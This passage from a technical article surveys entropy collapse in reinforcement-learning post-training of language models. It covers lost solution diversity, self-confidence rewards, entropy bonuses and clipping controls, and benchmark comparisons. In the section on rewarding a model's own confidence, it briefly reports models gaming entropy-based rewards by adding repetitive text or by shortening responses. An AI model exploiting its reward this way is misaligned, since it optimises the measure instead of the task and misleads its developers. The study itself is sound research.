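| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The headline result is a fall in coverage of up to 67% between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run. Coverage still ended slightly higher than the base model's. The base model produced a valid format less than 3% of the time, so early training taught it to express solutions it had been unable to present properly. Later training removed most of that variety. Between steps 150 and 275 the model lost accuracy as well as coverage, so the narrowing at that stage brought no benefit.

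The loss also affected puzzles that the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, average coverage fell from 56% to 29%. This does no harm if any correct answer will do, but it does on puzzles where the remaining routes fail. At step 275, the model failed all 2,048 attempts on each of 33 puzzles that it could solve at step 50.

To locate the change, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability the PPO model assigned to them early and late in training. The log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats in the part up to the first arithmetic operation and by 0.28 nats in the rest. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. The largest single drop was on the first number, where different solutions diverge, which suggests that the drops don't only reflect a change in the model's phrasing.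 Over the six to ten tokens that usually remain after the first operation, the PPO model's drop of 0.28 nats per token still makes the rest of a solution 5 to 16 times less likely.

Zhou and Li then tested neglected routes by choosing an entrance, writing a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting the model continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model completed a valid solution through the chosen entrance 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because puzzles had two or three possible entrances on average, and even a model that chose evenly among them would often start with another one. Comparing results over time avoids this problem. With the opening supplied, success rose from 11.3% at step 50 to 21.2% at step 275, so training had made the model better at finishing these routes even as it became less likely to start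 them.

Routes that seemed to have vanished also remained about as usable as before. There were 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 responses at step 275. When the model was given the opening for one of these, it reached a valid solution 47.5% of the time at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275, a difference within the margin of error.

Countdown solutions are short, and the first step determines much of the rest. Zhou and Li looked for the same effect on six mathematics benchmarks by measuring the entropy of the first calculation in each response.

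| Model, about 7 billion parameters | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5, after verifiable rewards | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3, after verifiable rewards | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

In one word problem about baking cookies, the Qwen base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After training on rewards, it never did this in 64 responses and nearly always set up an equation instead. Both models solved the problem, so losing the backwards method did no harm there. Across the benchmarks, the trained Qwen model lost 30% of its first-calculation entropy with no drop in pass@64. When Zhou and Li gave it first calculations that it had stopped using, it reached a right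 answer 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on harder ones.

Olmo 3 improved at both one and 64 attempts during its reward stage, while this entropy fell by only 10%. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce coverage. However, the comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity in Olmo 3. It also cannot show which part of the Olmo recipe made the difference.

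### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

If lower entropy were enough to improve a model, training should work without telling the model which answers are right. Several projects have tried this by rewarding the model for being confident or for agreeing with its own most common answer.

A made-up case shows how rewarding the majority answer can raise accuracy. Suppose A, B, C and D in the four-response example are a model's final answers, and A is right on 60% of problems and B on the other 40%. The model's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 36%, and its pass@8 is 97%. Training that rewards the majority answer moves all the probability to A. Accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are correct, and pass@8 falls to 60% because every attempt gives A.

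In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed this process with the KL-penalised target distribution. As with any reward of 1 or 0, one full step to the target multiplies the odds of the rewarded majority answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64% after one step, 83% after two and 93% after three. A real update moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely.

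They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself improved accuracy as much as rewarding correct answers did, or slightly more, but entropy fell faster. Later the model agreed with itself more and more often while its accuracy on new problems declined. They tried five such rewards under many settings. Nearly all eventually failed, and even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Some rewards based on probability led to very short responses, while some based on entropy led the model to add repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict and lower the average entropy.

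When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems, it kept its initial answer, right or wrong, in 22 of 25 runs and became more confident in it. This fits their theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the later decline in accuracy. If the majority answer to each problem stayed fixed, accuracy would level off, as it does at 60% in the made-up case. For accuracy to fall, updates on some problems must make the answers to others worse. The effect of training-set size also supports this explanation. With 32 or 128 problems, the model's answers came to agree without a collapse, but with 512 or more the model collapsed, possibly because a larger set pushes it towards general habits that produce agreement on any problem.

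These experiments show that reducing entropy can raise accuracy by itself, as long as the answers a model assigns the highest probability tend to be right. They also show that the benefit is limited to the information already in the model's confidence.

### Whether entropy is the cause

Most of the evidence so far compares models before and after training, when many things have changed besides entropy. Experiments that deliberately change entropy, or something closely tied to it, are a better test. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports several on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including one that used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep per-token entropy near its starting value. The table shows these results alongside those of other researchers.

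| Change | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable entropy bonus (Jin and colleagues) | Near its starting value | Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, and passed that of ordinary GRPO |
| Restraint on a few tokens, 32-billion-parameter model (Cui and colleagues) | Much higher than with GRPO | Average accuracy of 52.2%, against 45.8% with GRPO |
| Fixed entropy bonus (Cui and colleagues) | Stable at the right setting | No improvement over other methods |
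| About 600 training problems instead of 17,000 (Jin and colleagues) | Lower | Similar accuracy |
| Higher sampling temperature after training (Yue and colleagues) | Raised to match the base model's | pass@k slightly better, but still below the base model's |
| Reward for the majority answer (He and colleagues) | Fell faster than with true rewards | Accuracy rose, then fell |

The adjustable bonus shows that a model can gain accuracy without giving up entropy, so the trade-off in Cui and colleagues' curve cannot be a general law. But higher entropy doesn't reliably help either. Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the entropy level they set and performance, even though both of their methods for preserving entropy raised average scores. Those methods change which tokens the model learns from, which could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the remaining entropy.

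Raising the sampling temperature directly tests whether per-token entropy is what matters for pass@k. If the trained model had lost solutions only because its token probabilities had become too concentrated, flattening them should have brought those solutions back. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. As with text-davinci-002, a higher temperature gives more probability to useless tokens as well as useful ones, so it can restore entropy without bringing back the neglected methods.

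Correlations within training runs are also mixed. Jin and colleagues found that responses became less diverse as entropy fell, but that entropy predicted accuracy poorly. On five mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. The correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five, from 0.13 to 0.59, which fits the idea that variety matters more when a user can make many attempts. On programming problems, which were not in the training data, the correlation with average accuracy was −0.89, so accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell, though this does not show that lower entropy caused the improvement.

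Petrenko and colleagues argue that a model's entropy throughout training matters more than its final entropy. They added up each model's entropy up to a given checkpoint and found that checkpoints with higher totals scored better on new tasks. Two runs with similar entropy for most of training had about the same accuracy, even if their entropy differed in the last steps. This makes sense if entropy helps the model find good responses early enough to learn from them. But a running total can only grow, and accuracy also tends to rise as training continues, so some of the correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect.

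The relationship was stronger on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, than on AIME problems. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models had already seen so much competition mathematics that they mainly needed to sharpen existing skills, whereas AppWorld required them to discover new ones. Their best AppWorld score came from RLOO with the more precise number format. RLOO does not explicitly control entropy, though it trains only on fresh samples.

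Lower entropy may do more harm when a model goes on to train on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either AIME problems or AppWorld, then switched it to the other task. Averaged over three runs, models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did much worse in the second stage than models whose training had preserved it, whichever task came first. Their description suggests that each model kept its own algorithm after the switch. If so, the difference could come from how the algorithms learn the second task as well as from the entropy left over from the first.

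Lower entropy also comes with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether it is right. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave its correct responses higher probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The researchers then trained with different entropy bonuses, including a negative one that rewarded low entropy. The more entropy a model lost, the more overconfident it became and the less its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers varied the bonus directly, this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation within a single run, though it comes from one model trained only on mathematics.

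## Entropy bonuses and other controls on entropy

The entropy bonus that Jin and colleagues varied is the oldest way to keep a policy from concentrating too soon. It adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(y)] + α H(π)

The entropy coefficient α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective with a uniform reference distribution, so its target follows from the earlier derivation. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves a softmax of the rewards:

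π\*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Σ exp(r(y′)/α)

The table compares this target with the KL-penalised one when the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The KL penalty uses the example's original probabilities as its reference.

| Term added | Weight | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| KL penalty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
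| Entropy bonus | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00004 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00001 | 1.7 |

The bonus makes B and C equally likely because they earn the same reward, while the KL penalty keeps their original ratio of three to two. The difference matters most when the reference model is already narrow. Suppose all four responses are equally good, but the reference model gives A a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The KL-penalised target is then the reference model itself, with an effective number of 1.2, whatever the value of β. With an entropy bonus of any size, the target is uniform and the effective number is 4. A KL penalty therefore preserves whatever variety the reference model had, without rewarding variety itself. An entropy bonus rewards variety regardless of whether the responses are fluent or make sense.

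Some developers add the bonus for exploration. A policy learns only from the responses it samples, so training cannot reinforce a good response that has become too rare to be sampled. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy almost stops learning. Developers who only want exploration can phase out the bonus before training ends. Others want variety in the finished model and have to keep the bonus to the end, because without it the objective again favours the single best response. A permanent bonus lowers the average reward, from 1 to 0.96 for the target in the table at α = 0.1. Most researchers working on reasoning models aim for exploration and judge the result by accuracy.

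### From function optimisation to simulated robots

In 1991, Williams and Peng applied reinforcement learning to function optimisation, the search for the inputs that give a function its highest value. They used an entropy term to keep the search from settling on one region too early and missing a better one. Cui and colleagues trace maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which makes entropy part of the goal, to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. In that framework, the objective adds entropy to the reward at every step, so an agent favours situations that leave it several good ways to continue. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, combined this objective with deep networks and became a standard method for controlling simulated robots.

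By then many researchers in reinforcement learning considered the entropy term necessary. People who train language models disagree about whether to keep it.

### Why a plain bonus suits language models badly

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the trouble to how many options a language model has and how often it must choose. In the usual robot tasks, an agent sets between three and six continuous controls for up to about a thousand steps, and a slightly random movement is usually still usable. A language model picks from more than 100,000 tokens several thousand times in a row, and a random token is nearly always nonsense.

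Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is certain of each next token, and training spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Entropy rises by about 0.175 nats per token. Moving the same 1% to one sensible alternative would raise it by only 0.056 nats, so the entropy bonus is about three times as large for the even spread, which is almost all nonsense. With that spread, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain ten stray tokens on average, and only about one response in 23,000 would contain none.

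The reward can fail to prevent this, even though a response full of stray tokens rarely reaches the right answer, because the bonus builds up over a long response. GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole response and then averages over the tokens, which divides the influence of the reward by the length. The usual bonus is also an average over tokens, so the two divisions cancel, and the policy in effect gains α for every nat of response entropy. A response with 0.175 nats at each of 1,000 positions has 175 nats of entropy. At α = 0.005, this adds 0.88, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for a right answer. The comparison is rough, because GRPO also rescales its advantages.

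An entropy explosion can also start suddenly. Chen and colleagues show that the slope of entropy with respect to a token's logit is −p(ln p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy. When H is 0.3, the slope at a probability of 10⁻⁸ is so small that the bonus hardly moves the token, but at 10⁻⁴ it is about 5,000 times as large. The probability of nonsensical tokens therefore rises very slowly until it becomes noticeable, and then much faster.

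Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced such an explosion by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 0.005. Entropy exploded at step 40, and they compared the resulting model with the original on a competition problem. The original had high entropy at only a few positions, often at words such as "Once" or "Then" that begin a new step of the argument. After the explosion, the model's distribution for the first token was almost uniform over the vocabulary, nearly every later position had high entropy, and the text was meaningless. They suggest a chain reaction in which each stray token makes the following ones harder to predict.

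Even without a bonus, entropy can rise because a model produces more nonsense. *DAPO* (2025) describes training in which every response had the same weight, regardless of length. Each token in a long response therefore counted for less, so training hardly penalised long stretches of gibberish or repetition, and both entropy and response length grew. Giving every token in the batch equal weight made this growth healthier.

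### Testing the coefficient

Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than with other methods. By the rough calculation for a 1,000-token response, one stray token in a hundred would be worth 0.02 at α = 0.0001, 0.18 at 0.001, 0.88 at 0.005 and 1.75 at 0.01. The explosion at 0.01 is therefore unsurprising, since the bonus there outweighed the reward for a right answer.

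The usable range is narrow and differs between projects. The value that held entropy steady for Cui and colleagues made it explode for Jiang and colleagues, who saw no explosion at 0.001. Even a setting that works improves results only slightly. In the tests of Jiang and colleagues, a plain bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 44.5%. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which covers training on only a few examples, reports that a plain bonus often produced incoherent text and did poorly on many tasks. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 in its first version and exploded in the next two.

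Cui and colleagues also found that a KL penalty towards the reference model kept entropy stable but lowered performance. The penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including those that lead to more right answers. *DAPO* leaves it out, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

A fixed coefficient also does not adjust as entropy changes during a run. Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, was trained with a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below a target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the coefficient then changes by a fixed step at each update. Entropy can still fall a long way before the bonus takes effect. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-OR1 had lost more than half of its token entropy. The adjustable bonus of Jin and colleagues is the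 best evidence that a bonus on all tokens can help.

### A higher upper clip

*DAPO* changes PPO's clipping instead of adding a term to the objective. Clipping limits how much one batch can raise or lower a token's probability. *DAPO* raises the upper limit ε from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so a token in a right answer with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. If the token reached the limit in ten batches in a row, its probability would compound to 0.12 with the higher limit and 0.06 with the ordinary one. Tokens that hit the upper limit in the *DAPO* runs had an average probability below 0.2, as one would expect if the limit mainly holds back rare tokens. Loosening the lower limit as well would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong answers towards zero.

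The higher clip kept entropy from collapsing in a run on Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38% when the higher clip was added to the recipe, a gain of less than one problem on a set of 30. The full set of changes raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the largest step, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems that the model always or never solved.

The higher clip sets no target for entropy, so nothing stops entropy from rising too far. Petrenko and colleagues saw it rise uncontrollably when they trained Qwen3-32B with DAPO on AppWorld. When Cui and colleagues used the higher clip, it helped at first, but training later became unstable and performance declined.

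### Restraining a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the tokens that lower entropy most according to the covariance formula. Both score each token in the batch by its term in the covariance, as in the earlier breakdown of Qwen2.5-7B's first training step. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the gradient.

KL-Cov ranks the tokens by score and selects the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model or the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The selected tokens stay in the gradient but are penalized when the model's policy departs from the one that generated the batch. This slows changes to their probabilities. Because the policy that generates the batch is updated each time, the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point, whereas a KL penalty towards the reference model does. Cui and colleagues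 make eight updates per batch, and the penalty has an effect only from the second, because at the first the model is still identical to the policy that generated the batch.

With Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO averaged 45.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for the higher clip, 50.3% for Clip-Cov and 52.2% for KL-Cov. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, with KL-Cov raising accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose much less, from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused ability from pretraining, which continued exploration let it reach.

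Both methods can also adjust the level of entropy. Removing more tokens in Clip-Cov or strengthening the penalty in KL-Cov raises entropy, and the entropy curve is steadier with KL-Cov.

### Controllers that follow entropy

Petrenko and colleagues adjust the pressure on entropy automatically. Their REPO method changes each token's advantage:

A′ = A − bL

L is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position, and b is an adjustable weight. In the four-response example, L is 0.36 for A and −1.02 for D. With b = 0.1, A's advantage falls by 0.04 and D's rises by 0.10. Petrenko and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an update with a positive b always leaves entropy higher than the same update with b = 0.

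One version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs less memory. Computing the bonus exactly requires the full next-token distribution at every position, or 1.5 billion probabilities for a 10,000-token response and a 150,000-token vocabulary. REPO needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

The version that Petrenko and colleagues tested, REPO-R, makes b proportional to the size of the advantage, b = ζ|A|. For a rare token with L = −4 and ζ = 0.05, the advantage grows by 20% in a right answer, and the penalty shrinks by 20% in a wrong one. When all the responses to a problem are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and REPO-R does nothing. A plain bonus would keep flattening the distribution on such problems, with no reward signal to counteract it.

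A simple controller sets ζ. It records the policy's entropy at the start of training and begins with ζ = 0.001. After each round, it doubles ζ if entropy is below the recorded value and halves ζ if entropy is above it. When ζ becomes very small, the controller flips its sign so that it can also lower entropy. The absolute value of ζ never exceeds 0.05.

ADAPO applies the same idea to clipping. It keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and starts the upper limit at 0.28. Each round, it raises the upper limit by 5% if entropy is below its starting value and lowers it by 5% if entropy is above, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32. From 0.28, the upper limit takes three rounds of increases to reach 0.32, or seven rounds of decreases to reach 0.2, where the clipping is symmetrical.

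On AppWorld and AIME, REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO. REPO-R and ADAPO both kept entropy steady, and REPO-R also left the model better able to learn a second task. But RLOO, without any entropy control, had the best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one. RLOO has to generate new responses after every update, which slows training spread across many machines. REPO and ADAPO are most useful to developers for whom this would be too slow.

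### Bonuses on selected tokens

In a method called SIREN, Jiang and colleagues keep the bonus but limit where it applies. At each position they take the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share, rescale those probabilities to sum to one, and compute entropy within the set. If the share were 90% in the four-response example, the set would be A, B and C, with an entropy of 1.06. Nonsensical tokens almost always fall outside the set, so raising their probability doesn't increase the bonus.

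SIREN then keeps only the most uncertain positions in each response. Instead of maximising entropy, it penalises the squared difference between the current entropy and its value at the start of training, so increases and decreases of the same size are penalised equally. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.2% for training without any bonus. When the model's most common answer out of several attempts was used, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.6%.

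*Taming the Thinker* (2026) varies the number of selected tokens with the difficulty of the problem. It samples a group of responses and calculates the share, *a*, that are right. It selects the most uncertain tokens in proportion to *a* in right responses and to 1 − *a* in wrong ones. With a base rate of 20% and 1,000 tokens per response, if seven of eight responses are right, it selects 175 tokens in each right response and 25 in the wrong one. If only one is right, the numbers are reversed. It then penalises the selected tokens in right responses to easy problems and rewards those in wrong responses to hard ones, which encourages exploration mainly where the model still fails.

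Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, restrict a KL penalty, rather than a bonus, to the roughly 5% of tokens where they find that premature overconfidence does the most damage. They report consistent gains in mathematics. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues for sustaining entropy in successful responses and reducing it in failed ones. This approach comes closest to separating harmful from harmless loss, since it is meant to keep H(right) high while letting the variety of mistakes shrink.

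The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that entropy regularisation should operate on tokens rather than whole sequences, but *PAEC* (2026) argues that ignoring "non-critical" tokens may discard useful information. A more basic problem is that a bonus on uncertain tokens could raise entropy entirely by producing more ways to phrase the same solution.

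### Entropy on a schedule

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Entrocraft, a method that makes entropy follow a planned curve by filtering the sampled responses before each update. If entropy is below the planned range, Entrocraft keeps only responses with negative advantages. If entropy is above the range, it keeps only those with positive advantages. Within the range, it keeps them all.

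Entrocraft relies on the fact that rewarding a likely response lowers entropy, while penalising one raises it. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for real networks, whose responses don't have separate logits, and they found that Qwen3-4B-Base's responses were likely enough on average during training for this to apply. If entropy is too low and two of eight responses are right, Entrocraft trains only on the six wrong ones. The method needs no entropy bonus or change to the objective.

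Training with a constant target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model was usually right, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few wrong responses. Li and colleagues therefore lowered the target range linearly over the course of training, from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. A cosine decline was also stable but did slightly worse.

The table shows average accuracy after 100,000 and 400,000 training samples.

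| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 | MATH-500, 400,000 | AIME 2025, 100,000 | AIME 2025, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Higher upper clip | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

GRPO gained almost nothing from the last 300,000 samples, while all three controls on entropy kept improving on AIME. Clip-Cov reached 79.7% on MATH-500 at 300,000 samples, before its entropy exploded. According to the abstract, Entrocraft also raises pass@K by 50%. In the main comparison, pass@32 on AIME rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, or from 12 to 14 of the 30 problems.

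Chen and colleagues control entropy by making the clipping limits wider for rare tokens and narrower for common ones. Widening the upper limit for rare tokens in correct answers raises entropy, and widening the lower limit for rare tokens in wrong answers reduces it. By switching between the two, they made entropy rise and then fall, fall, rise and fall again, or swing up and down by smaller and smaller amounts. They report that these schedules prevented entropy collapse and improved results on several benchmarks.

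### How large the gains are

Several methods now appear in experiments by more than one group. The averages below come from different sets of mathematics benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Plain bonus | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 47.0% |
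| Higher upper clip | Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% |
| Higher upper clip | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Clip-Cov | Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| Clip-Cov | Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Clip-Cov | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| KL-Cov | Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% |
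| KL-Cov | Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 46.1% |
| Entrocraft | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 53.0% |

Every group found the largest gain for its own method, and the gains of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov shrank or disappeared when others tested them. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and these methods are sensitive to their settings. The table's figure for Entrocraft is the mean of its three benchmark scores, whereas the paper reports 53.5%. Entrocraft's gain also depends on the algorithm it is added to. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses, it raised the average only from 47.4% to 49.8%. For models of this size, it is safer to expect an improvement of one or two points than the larger gains. No other group in the table repeated the 32-billion-parameter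 experiment in which KL-Cov gained 6.4 points.

### Telling convergence from collapse

Entropy should fall when a model learns to avoid mistakes, so a falling curve is not by itself a reason to intervene. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look at reward as well as entropy. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. From the sixth training step on, generating the responses for each step took 25 minutes on average, so they had a strong reason to notice early when training had stopped being useful.

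Tai and colleagues' rule compares moving averages of entropy and of the score for correct answers with the averages one window earlier. It reports premature collapse when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least a set amount while the score has changed by less than another set amount. Suppose the limits are 0.05 nats for entropy and 0.01 for the score. If entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.25 while the score rises from 0.50 to 0.58, the model is converging usefully. If entropy then falls from 0.25 to 0.10 while the score rises only from 0.600 to 0.605, the rule counts this as a sign of collapse. The score excludes the small bonuses and penalties for behaviour that they add to the reward, since these could hide a plateau.

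Once the rule applies, they return to the last checkpoint before the collapse, raise the entropy coefficient to 0.005 and lower the learning rate by a quarter. They avoid a strong bonus at the start because the model already explores a lot early in training, and extra pressure to explore could keep it from using what it has just learned. In their run, entropy recovered after they returned to step 20, and the model did better on validation questions than the version that continued without going back.

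Entropy can fall while reward stays flat both when a model has stopped exploring and when it has reached the limit of its ability, so the rule cannot distinguish the two cases. One way to find out is to go back and try again. If the score then rises, the first plateau was premature. But Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together, in one run of 25 steps, so the recovery does not establish that the extra entropy caused it.

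Anyone monitoring entropy also has to watch for increases. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy consistently rose when reward collapsed, across the models and datasets it studied. Suppressing the updates that raise entropy made training more stable. In runs prone to reward collapse, suppressing the updates that lower entropy, as a method against entropy collapse would, made reward collapse sooner.

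### The right level of entropy

Nobody has established how much entropy a policy should have. Petrenko and colleagues aim for the value at the start of training, as do Jiang and colleagues, who measure it only over selected tokens. Li and colleagues let entropy decline to between 0.1 and 0.2, and one schedule of Chen and colleagues lets it fall to a fifth of its starting value before raising it again. All four groups report better results than ordinary training. Cui and colleagues saw no link between the entropy level they set and performance, and they leave open whether an optimal value exists. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* concludes that the way entropy changes over time matters more than its level.

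The evidence for lowering the entropy target during training is weaker than it looks. Entrocraft's constant target failed because the method, which controls entropy by discarding responses, ran out of wrong responses. An entropy bonus would not have this problem. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting value, and accuracy kept rising.

An entropy target that works for one model may not suit another. Before reward training, the models that Wu and colleagues measured had token entropies between 0.18 and 0.44, so a target of 0.6 would require each of them to become more random, at least at the sampling temperature of that test. A model's starting entropy is not a natural target either, because it depends on how much supervised fine-tuning came before. All of these controllers regulate per-token entropy, which can rise while answer entropy falls.

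## Objectives that reward several good answers

An entropy bonus rewards variety whether the added answers are right or wrong. Suppose A, B and C in the four-response example are right and D is wrong. A policy that gives the three right answers equally often could raise its entropy from 1.10 to 1.39 by giving D just as often. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports experiments in which two methods for encouraging variety, R1-Zero-Div and DQO, raised entropy substantially without a matching gain in reasoning. Other objectives are designed to reward only useful variety.

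### What a score for one response leaves out

A reward that scores each response separately cannot give a varied policy a higher expected reward than one that always gives the top-scoring response. Suppose a user asks twice and wants two different answers. A policy that always gives A, or always gives B, never satisfies this user, but one that chooses between A and B with equal probability each time succeeds half the time. No score for single responses can rank this mixed policy above both of the others, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

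People's preferences depend on what else a model says, since a good joke is worth less to someone who has already heard it from the same model. Raters could mark down the number 97 if a model overused it, but the model would then overuse another number and the developers would need new ratings. Showing raters several replies from each model at once would let them judge variety directly, but training would then have to divide the credit for each set among its replies. The alternative is to make the reward for a response depend on how likely the model already is to produce it.

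### Equal probability for every good response

GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for an acceptable reward. Among the sampled responses that reach it, MARA chooses the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward r(y) with

r̄(y) = r(y), if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)], if r(y) ≥ τ

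The KL-penalised target multiplies π₀(y) by exp(r̄(y)/β). For an acceptable response π₀(y) cancels, which leaves π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), the same value for all of them.

In the four-response example, let A, B, C and D have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, with τ = 0.8 and β = 0.1. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 1.03, C's becomes 1.07, and D's stays at 0. The table compares the targets, with expected reward calculated from the original rewards.

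| β | Effective number, ordinary | Effective number, MARA | Expected reward, ordinary | Expected reward, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

With MARA, a weaker penalty removes D but leaves A, B and C equally likely. The average reward is lower because MARA treats a reward of 0.8 the same as a reward of 1. At τ = 0.9, only A would qualify, and the variety would disappear again. When the range of rewards is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at an upper percentile of each batch.

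MARA needs no measure of how similar two responses are, so it equalises probability across responses rather than across ideas. An idea with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. MARA also cancels the reference model's preference for fluent text among responses above the threshold. If a reward model overrates an awkward phrasing, MARA raises the reward for that phrasing further because it is rare.

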